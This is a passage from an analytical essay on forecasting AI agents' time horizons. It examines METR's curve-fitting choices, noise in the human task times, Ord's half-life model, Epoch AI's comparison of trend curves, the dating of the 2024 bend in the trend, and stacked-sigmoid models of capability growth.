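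The larger risk for an extrapolation is that f is known only up to about 30 hours, where the tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same nearly straight line. If tasks between a day and a month of human time were about equally hard for AI, a modest gain in ability would add weeks to the horizon. If difficulty rose more steeply there, the horizon would stall even as agents kept improving at the same rate. Their data do not include the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, which someone could now use to check f beyond 30 hours.

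### Whether one number describes an agent

Two agents with the same horizon can have different patterns of failure. One may fail some easy tasks but occasionally finish very long ones, while the other may reliably finish tasks of up to an hour but almost always fail longer ones. If reasoning models and chat models differed in this way, a single ability score would hide it. Unlike the shared-slope formula, METR's original formula allows for this difference by giving each agent its own slope.

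In a March research note, METR (2026) compared giving each agent its own slope with using one shared slope. For each agent, it held out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. The shared slope predicted best of all the curves tested, on both measures of error. METR also tried moving each agent's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions improved as the slopes got closer to it. Most of the apparent differences in slope between agents are therefore noise. This counts against a large difference between model families, though a more direct test would fit one slope to the chat models and another to the reasoning models.

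Separate slopes can also mislead anyone who compares 50% with 80% horizons. METR (2026) explained in January that its formula fits the whole success curve with only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at tasks around its 20% horizon can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length. A new model family that did better on long tasks could therefore look less reliable on short tasks even if it failed no more of them.

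Agents with a common slope can still differ in the kinds of task they do well, and Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, about 15% of the total, in case developers had trained on them. Most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of the drop came from the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On one of them, training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems in general.

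A strength in one type of work made the horizon two-thirds longer. If a new model family excels at a type of task that is common among the longest ones, its horizon will rise in the same way, and the chart will appear to show progress on every type of task. Nguyen and Fithian list whether one number is enough among the conditions for a valid time horizon, but they assume that it is and do not test it.

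### Ord's half-life model

There is an even simpler account of how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the probability. Tasks would behave like this if they consisted of many steps in a row, all of which had to go right, and agents seldom recovered from a mistake.

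If the model held, every doubling of the horizon would mean that an agent failed half as often per minute of human work, whether the horizon was two minutes or two days. The model would also explain why 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, because halving the failure rate doubles both.

It also predicts how the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes would have a 99% horizon of nearly two minutes, whereas METR's formula with a slope of 0.6 gives 38 seconds.

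Ord plotted his half-life curves over METR's success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's curves, with one parameter per agent instead of two. He calls the evidence suggestive and asks for a formal comparison. The half-life model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was four times as long, which is close enough given the noise, but Kwa and colleagues' 50% horizons were four to six times their 80% horizons.

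METR's March note provides further evidence from a Weibull curve, which is Ord's curve with an added parameter that lets the failure rate rise or fall with task length. It predicted held-out results about as well as METR's usual curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, or a little under a fifth after a correction for noisy human times. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The failure rate per minute therefore seems to be lower on longer tasks.

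The flat region is even harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate. An agent with a half-life of 4 minutes should complete only 0.6% of half-hour tasks, but in METR's data the success rate hardly changes between 4-minute and half-hour tasks.

Ord anticipates part of this. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them gives a curve that falls more slowly than any single task's would, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. People's success rate in METR's data also fell slowly, from about 50% at an hour and a half to above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, but that halves the success rate with each doubling of task length, while his rule squares it.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the slow decline may come from pooling people of different skill. The half-life model is useful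 for roughly converting between reliability levels, but the evidence for it is too weak to prove that all doublings are equal.

### Errors in the human times

All these curves depend on the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is a researcher's estimate instead of a timing.

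Random errors of this size bias the top of the scale. The longest recorded times tend to be too long, because random error helped make them the longest, and agents that succeed on those tasks get horizons that are too long as well. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, recording how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so noise in the human times probably makes the latest part of the trend a little too steep.

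ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

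Such a shift doesn't change the slope, but it changes the date at which the line reaches a fixed target, such as a month of human work. The date moves by the same amount however far ahead the forecast reaches. If every recorded time were too short by a factor of 2.3, correcting the times would move every point up by 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the line would then reach the target about five months earlier. If the recorded times were too long by the same factor, it would reach the target about five months later.

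The slope would change if the error depended on task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that can't be checked with the public data. Suppose the testers on eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those on five-minute tasks. A typical tester would then need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, and the two lengths would be 7.6 doublings apart instead of 6.6. A measured doubling time of 131 days over that range would become about 114 days, so progress would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

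The same distinction applies to Witkin's harsher criticism, in *Against the METR graph*, that the results depend on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. An unrepresentative group of testers could easily make all the horizons too high or too low, but it would distort the growth rate only if it were unrepresentative in different ways on short and long tasks.

### METR's correction of March 2026

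Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized steep success curves, which METR now describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong agent succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. For a weak agent, which fails most tasks, a shallower curve tends to move the crossing to shorter tasks. The penalty therefore raised the newest horizons and lowered the oldest, which made the trend too steep. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling.

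The curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. METR's formula gives a strong agent an almost perfect success rate on tasks that take a few seconds, but real agents sometimes fail them. Fitting the curve to those failures flattens all of it, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

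METR's note shows how much the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 depends on such choices:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected formula | 12 hours |
| Success on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| One slope for all agents | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

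(The shared-slope figure follows from METR's noise-corrected value and the percentage by which the correction changed it.)

All the alternatives are lower than the published value, and older models change less, so the published trend since 2023 is more likely to be too steep than too flat. Even the most extreme alternative changes the growth rate only moderately. GPT-4, released 35 months before Claude Opus 4.6, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. A line through just those two models has a doubling time of 4.7 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours and 5.5 months if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. A fit through all the models would change less.

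METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions. The choice of tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and most of the horizons produced by alternative modelling decisions stay within that range.

### Whether capability has a scale at all

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, has a more basic objection. To say how much better one AI is than another, or whether progress is speeding up, we need an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Exam marks don't form such a scale, since a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets 4. Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability has the same limitation, so we can use it to rank systems but not to tell how far apart they are.

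Lewis argues that a ratio of the times humans take on tasks need not be a ratio of capabilities, so time horizons are not an exception just because minutes have a true zero and true ratios. On METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from one version to the next would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd.

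He also offers an explanation for the exponential trend. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty relative to that person's ability. A practised adult can recite a times table in seconds, but might need weeks for a graduate mathematics exam question that takes a doctoral student an hour. Nobody would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If people's times do grow this way, steady growth in AI ability will produce exponential growth in the length of task that agents can manage.

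METR's results are consistent with this view. Lewis finds that each doubling of the time horizon is associated with an agent completing about six percentage points more of the tasks. The tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, or nearly 17 doublings, so if they were spread evenly, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. Progress that is linear in the percentage score is therefore exponential when measured in minutes.

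Much of this objection doesn't apply if a forecaster makes claims only about human time. A prediction that agents will complete half of all month-long software tasks by a certain date doesn't quantify their capability, and we can check it by timing people and testing agents. Opus 4.6's horizon can be two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's without Opus 4.6 being two and a half times as capable. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, warns that slopes and turning points in benchmark scores have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units. Human time is closer to a natural unit than most scores are.

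One part of the objection applies to human time as well, because a task's length depends on who does it. METR's staff were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks taken from METR's own code, a difference of more than three doublings. A forecast in human time therefore needs a fixed reference group. METR's skilled newcomer is harder to define for a month-long project than for a ten-minute task, because the newcomer learns a good deal during the month.

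Lewis's objection still applies fully to claims about how fast AI itself is improving. A forecaster can say that horizons doubled more often per year among reasoning models than among chat models, if the data support this. But to say that reasoning training made AI improve faster, the forecaster needs a scale of ability. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates provide one in log-odds of success on METR's tasks, but its even spacing comes from their choice of a logistic curve. Another curve could fit the same results about as well and space the agents differently.

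## Choosing between one line, a bend and separate lines

A forecaster's conclusion about whether horizons doubled faster among reasoning models than among chat models depends partly on the curve they fit. A single straight line gives both families the same slope, so it cannot show a difference, while fitting a separate line to each will nearly always show one. This is because two sets of noisy points seldom have exactly the same slope. The forecaster therefore has to compare several kinds of curve and check whether the more flexible ones predict better, not just fit better.

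### The candidate curves

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a model's time horizon and t its release date in years. The simplest candidate is one line for every model:

y = a + b · t

Here b is the number of doublings a year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. A line can also bend at a breakpoint k:

y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − k)

The last term is zero before k, so the slope changes from b to b + c at that date and the line bends without jumping. Analysts rarely know k in advance, so a program tries many dates and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors.

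With one line per family, the date plays no special part:

y = aN + bN · t for non-reasoning models
y = aR + bR · t for reasoning models

If the new recipe causes only a level shift, the reasoning line is higher but parallel to the other. If it causes a slope change, the reasoning line is steeper, and a level shift can happen at the same time. With a level shift alone, a single line through both families is steeper than either family's own line, as in the invented example of families A and B.

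Growth may also speed up smoothly, with no sudden change at a particular date and no difference between families. The simplest such curve is a quadratic, y = a + b · t + c · t², with c above zero.

A single line has two free parameters, the quadratic has three, and the bend and the pair of lines have four each. Extra parameters always let a curve fit past data at least as well, so analysts correct for them. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) add a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of misfit. The penalty is 2 under AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of data points under BIC, and the curve with the lower total is better. Analysts can instead test how well each curve predicts AI models that were not used to fit it.

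METR explains on its web page why it uses a straight line on a logarithmic axis. For models released up to March 2025, that line fitted far better than linear growth in minutes or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve also looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. These comparisons don't settle whether the line bends, and few reasoning models existed in March 2025.

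### The effect of the starting date

A forecaster who keeps to one line still has to choose where it begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates on both sets of tasks, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released since | Original tasks | TH1.1 tasks | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
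| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times. The three periods all end with the same models, so the rows share most of their recent data and are not three separate measurements.

All these values predate a correction that lowered the newest horizons, described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction and the models added since have barely changed the values. Poleg, whose website reproduces METR's results up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

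Comparing three models shows why the starting date has such a large effect. On the TH1.1 tasks, the first version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 713 days later, has a horizon of 60 minutes. That 17-fold increase is 4.1 doublings, an average of one every 174 days. Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is another 2.4 doublings, an average of one every 113 days.

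The slower rate before Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes entirely from the 14 months after GPT-4. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the TH1.1 tasks, only half a doubling above GPT-4's. The horizon then doubled six times in the 560 days between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 93 days. A line that starts in 2024 is therefore steep, both because it leaves out most of the plateau after GPT-4 and because it starts from the plateau's low level.

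The plateau is also visible on the original tasks. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's values, lists five OpenAI and Anthropic models released between March 2023 and April 2024, with horizons between 5.4 and 8.5 minutes and no upward trend. In the year before, the horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, doubling every 115 days. METR could not test GPT-3.5 properly, so its horizon is a rough estimate. If it is approximately right, horizons grew for a year as fast as they did in the reasoning era, then barely grew the next year. Two or three years of fast growth are better evidence of a lasting change than one, but they are still a short part of the record.

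### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of the candidates. It tests them on four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the TH1.1 tasks;
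- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of problems, ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI estimated the mathematics and WeirdML scores with item-response theory, so a correct answer to a hard question is evidence of greater ability than one to an easy question. It then scaled the mathematics index so that the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI.

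Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, or the logarithm of the horizon, and t is the number of years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | constant rate |
| Reasoning split | one line for each family | a jump, a new rate or both |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two joined at a breakpoint if BIC favours that | constant rate that may change once |
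| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) | infinite score at date t0 |

METR's horizons are fitted as logarithms, so the global linear curve means exponential growth in minutes, and the exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

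Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting with only the data available at the time. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and predicted the horizons of later ones. It then added the next model to the fit, predicted again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The first fits for the other measures end later, in June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit's last model. On the logarithmic scale, an error of 0.69 means that the predicted horizon is wrong by a factor of two.

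The selection of models could also have affected the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between consecutive records. Daily values stop a period with many releases from counting for more than a quiet one. The main conclusions were the same in all four cases.

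Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. In those fits, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI also tested whether the top-ranked curve would change if it dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days. It kept every curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials. On each of the three measures that had sped up, several of the steepening curves also did well. Epoch AI therefore concludes that progress accelerated but that the data are not enough to determine the current growth rate. In Moss's analysis of METR's tasks, four trend shapes likewise fitted the past equally well.

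The reasoning split's win is also less impressive as a forecast than it sounds. Epoch AI wrote its list of curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had appeared in September 2024. Nobody could have fitted a separate reasoning line at the start of 2024. The split needs at least two reasoning models before it can differ from the single line, so its advantage comes only from predictions made since late 2024. The test shows that a forecaster who knows about a change of family should allow for it, but not that the forecaster could have predicted the change.

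WeirdML is the main evidence against a general acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models, so a bend could easily go undetected. The three measures on which progress did speed up depend largely on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

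### The date of the bend

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the bend should come no earlier than September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested 5,000 possible breakpoints on 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found the best fit at 8 April 2024, five months before that release. The ECI of the best models rose by 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint and by 15.5 points a year after it.

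The bent line has a lower AIC than the single line (43.6 against 48.8) and a lower BIC (47.0 against 50.4). These differences make the bent line about 13 times better supported on AIC and about 6 times on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. These figures probably overstate the support for the bend somewhat, because choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives a curve more freedom than one extra parameter usually does.

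The date of the bend is much less certain. Its 90% interval runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, entirely before the release of o1-preview. The increase in slope could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

For METR's horizons, the same page puts the bend in October 2024, just after o1-preview, with growth speeding up by 40%. An informal online reanalysis, also limited to METR's frontier models, puts it in late April 2024 instead. The analyst refitted the bent line thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median breakpoint was 2024.31, and half of the estimates fell between late February and early May. GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are non-reasoning models, came out after the median breakpoint, so they are on the faster line in this fit.

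Breakpoints are unstable, however, especially when the slopes on the two sides are similar, because moving the date then hardly changes how well the lines fit. In the reanalysis, 5% of the estimates fell at the beginning of 2023 or earlier. The narrow cluster of estimates in spring 2024 also makes the date look more certain than it is, because any two trials shared most of their models. For well-behaved estimates, removing a fifth of the data produces only about half the spread that new samples would. The trials also kept every horizon at its measured value, although many could be wrong by a factor of two.

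The analyst explained the same horizons differently after changing the curve fitted to them. At first, native chain of thought seemed an imperfect explanation for the bend, because o1-preview came out months after it. The analyst then fitted separate lines to models with and without native chain of thought, including models that had set no record, and took the result as good evidence that chain of thought was responsible.

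### Models that separate family from date

A bend in the trend at a certain date is hard to tell apart from a difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models because the two changes nearly coincide. If every non-reasoning model came out before o1-preview's release in September 2024 and every reasoning model came out from then on, separate lines for the two families would be the same as one line that breaks at that date, and no statistical test could show whether the family or the date mattered. Only non-reasoning models released after o1-preview can separate the two explanations. They should stay on the old line if the family matters, but be on the new one if something else sped up all AI development.

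Few such models come near the frontier. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI lists five that set a record among non-reasoning models:

| Model | Release | ECI | Below the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September version | September 2024 | 132.7 | 5.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 4.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, first version | December 2024 | 135.2 | 5.6 points |
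| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February version | February 2025 | 135.8 | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 6.2 points |

All five are below the 90% range that Epoch AI predicts for a new record-setting reasoning model on the same date. A general acceleration over time cannot explain that gap, so a model's family clearly affects its level on the ECI.

Comparing related models released close together leads to the same conclusion. DeepSeek's V3 has an ECI of 133.1, and its reasoning counterpart R1, released 25 days later, has 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, and the reasoning version scores 5.7 points higher. The advantage is much smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose reasoning version scores one point more than the ordinary model released the previous month.

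The effect on the slope is less clear. Epoch AI's straight lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. But the non-reasoning models don't fit their line well. GPT-4 is about three points above it, the next five record-setters are all below it, and the last four are all above it. Data that lie above a line at both ends and below it in the middle usually follow a curve that steepens.

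The record among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in less than 11 months to GPT-4.5. METR's original tasks show the same pattern. The table below compares the growth rates, calculated from the first and last model of each period.

| Models | Horizon, original tasks | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, from GPT-4 | doubles every 242 days | 5.8 points a year |
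| Non-reasoning, from spring 2024 | doubles every 98 days | 11.3 points a year |
| Reasoning, from September 2024 | doubles every 118 days | 14.9 points a year |

In the time-horizon data, the non-reasoning periods end with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning period runs from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5. In the ECI data, the non-reasoning periods end with GPT-4.5, and the reasoning period runs from o1-mini, released with o1-preview, to Claude Fable 5.

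Over their whole history, non-reasoning models have improved at less than half the rate of reasoning models, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. But since spring 2024 they have improved about three quarters as fast on the ECI and slightly faster on METR's tasks. Most of the difference in slope therefore seems to come from the slow year after GPT-4, when nobody had released a reasoning model.

These rates are rough. If GPT-4o's horizon were off by up to a factor of 1.5 relative to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the 98-day doubling time could be anywhere from 72 to 151 days. Starting in spring 2024, at the end of a plateau, also tends to raise the estimated growth rate.

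The plateau on the ECI depends on the score of GPT-4's first version, which could be anywhere from 121 to 130. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 scores only 121.9. If we measure from that version, the non-reasoning record rose by nearly 7 points a year up to April 2024, and the later acceleration was less than twofold.

Non-reasoning models do not seem to have fallen back to the old rate. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, but some later ones still answered without a long chain of thought. One of them, the first version of Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has an ECI of 140.6. Adding it extends the non-reasoning record to July 2025, with an average rise of about 10 points a year since April 2024.

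The paired models also show no widening gap. If reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models 6, the difference between them should have grown by about 4 points between January and July 2025. It was 6.6 points for the DeepSeek pair in January and 5.7 for the Qwen pair in July. However, two pairs from different developers cannot establish a trend, and the non-reasoning Qwen model may have benefited from methods developed for reasoning models.

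On METR's tasks, even the jump from non-reasoning to reasoning models is hard to see. The two types alternate as horizons rise, from 18 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22 for o1-preview, 29 for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1. Extending the non-reasoning trend from GPT-4o to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 43 minutes by the release of o1, slightly more than o1's own horizon. Long written reasoning may have helped more with exam-style questions than with using tools, which early reasoning models did poorly.

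Some models labelled "non-reasoning" may also have been trained differently from the others. Epoch AI cautions that longer written reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at run time all arrived within a few months of one another, though not always in the same models. If developers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet more reinforcement learning before they taught any model to write long chains of thought, it could share with the reasoning models the feature that matters for growth in time horizons.

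The evidence fits a general acceleration from about spring 2024, plus a separate jump for reasoning models on the ECI, better than it fits a change of family alone. Even without settling the cause, a forecaster can avoid counting the switch between families as part of the trend. On the TH1.1 tasks, the line since 2024 doubles every 89 days, or 17-fold growth a year, but it mixes both families and starts from the plateau. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both reasoning models, the doubling time is 113 days, or 9-fold growth a year. The slower rate is safer to extend because none of it comes from the switch, although it depends on only nine months of releases.

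### Whether the flat region caused the bend

The bend could also come from METR's scale. Between 2023 and early 2025, frontier models crossed the flat region from 2 to 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian don't discuss the bend, but we can use their ability scores to test this explanation, because the scores don't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. If the conversion had caused the bend, the bend would be missing from the scores. But the scores almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons after being shifted and stretched, and shifting and stretching can't remove a bend or change the ratio of the slopes on either side of it.

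The remaining mismatch is too small to hide the effect. An R² of 0.996 leaves 0.4% of the variance unexplained, so the typical mismatch is about 6% of the standard deviation of the logarithms. METR's horizons run from 2 seconds to at least 16 hours, a range of roughly 15 doublings, and a standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so the typical mismatch is less than half a doubling. The bend is several times larger. On the TH1.1 tasks, a straight line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 25 minutes at GPT-4o's release, but GPT-4o's actual horizon was about 5 minutes, which is 2.3 doublings lower.

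The timing also doesn't fit a flat region, which should make growth fast while models cross it and slow once they leave it. GPT-4 was already inside the region in March 2023, but the slowest growth on the chart came during the following year. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 110 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly inside the region, and 115 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5, entirely outside it. The TH1.1 tasks show some slowing, from 80 days to 113, so the flat region may have contributed modestly there. But even 113 days is much shorter than the long-run doubling time of 197 days.

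The ECI provides a further check, because its scale does not use minutes and it also bends in 2024. It is not fully independent evidence, because test-makers choose questions that are neither trivial nor impossible for the models of the day, which could distort both measures at about the same time. The spacing of the ability scores also depends on the assumption of a logistic curve. Part of the bend could therefore still be due to measurement, but the conversion of human time into difficulty could not explain it alone.

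This result applies to METR's published horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do convert difficulty back into minutes to get their horizons, so a forecaster who uses those should look for a bend in the ability scores instead, or leave out the models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

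## Finding out what drives the slope

The trend bent in 2024, so a forecaster has both a slow slope and a fast one to extrapolate. Which of them will last depends on what made time horizons grow. If new techniques replaced old ones as the old ones stopped producing gains, growth will continue only while more techniques arrive. If growth came from developers using more computing power, it will last as long as their computing power keeps growing at the same rate. The faster slope will fade if it came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, and it will get steeper if AI systems are now speeding up the research that improves them.

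### Stacked technologies

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat the curve as the work of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers later trained into it. Each follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, passes an inflection point halfway up and then levels off. The time horizon of a model released on date d is

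h = γ1 · b(d) · (1 + γ2 · r(d))

Here b and r are sigmoids that rise from 0 to 1. The number γ1 is the highest horizon a model can reach without reasoning, and γ2 sets how much fully developed reasoning adds. For a non-reasoning model, r is zero, so its horizon is γ1 · b(d). The highest horizon the two technologies can reach together is γ1 · (1 + γ2).

Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Growth comes mainly from b at first, then from the second factor as b levels off, so the horizon can appear to follow one steady exponential. Once r has also levelled off, the horizon stops growing unless a third technology contributes another factor.

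Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They offer it as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

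The evidence that base models levelled off is weak. Eight of the 15 models are non-reasoning models, and the last of them, the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out a month before the supposed inflection point. From then on the data contain only reasoning models, so the split of later growth between the base model and reasoning depends on the assumed S shapes. The reasoning curve depends on seven models, all released before its own inflection point.

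Ge and colleagues also prove a result about a simpler case, in which they multiply together equally steep sigmoids, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. With three technologies, the logarithm of the product at first grows by three units per unit of time, one from each. This rate drops by about one unit whenever a technology passes its inflection point, until it reaches zero. The curve bends downwards on a logarithmic chart, so this case can't explain why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted formula can, but only because it switches reasoning on at a particular date for models trained to reason.

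### The inflection date of June 2025

Ge and colleagues also fitted a single sigmoid to the same horizons, without separating the technologies, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted a sigmoid with an inflection point far in the future. The typical error of Ge and colleagues' sigmoid is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

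That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the curve that minimises errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Measuring errors in minutes also gives early models almost no weight, since an error of 50% is less than 3 minutes for GPT-4 but more than an hour for GPT-5. The inflection date therefore depends almost entirely on models from the last year or so.

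Later measurements are inconsistent with the date. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 to 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August. A sigmoid with its inflection point between them in June levels off at roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That measurement alone could be a fluke, but Claude Opus 4.6 later had a horizon of 12 hours on the TH1.1 tasks, and even the lowest alternative estimate for it, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above the ceiling.

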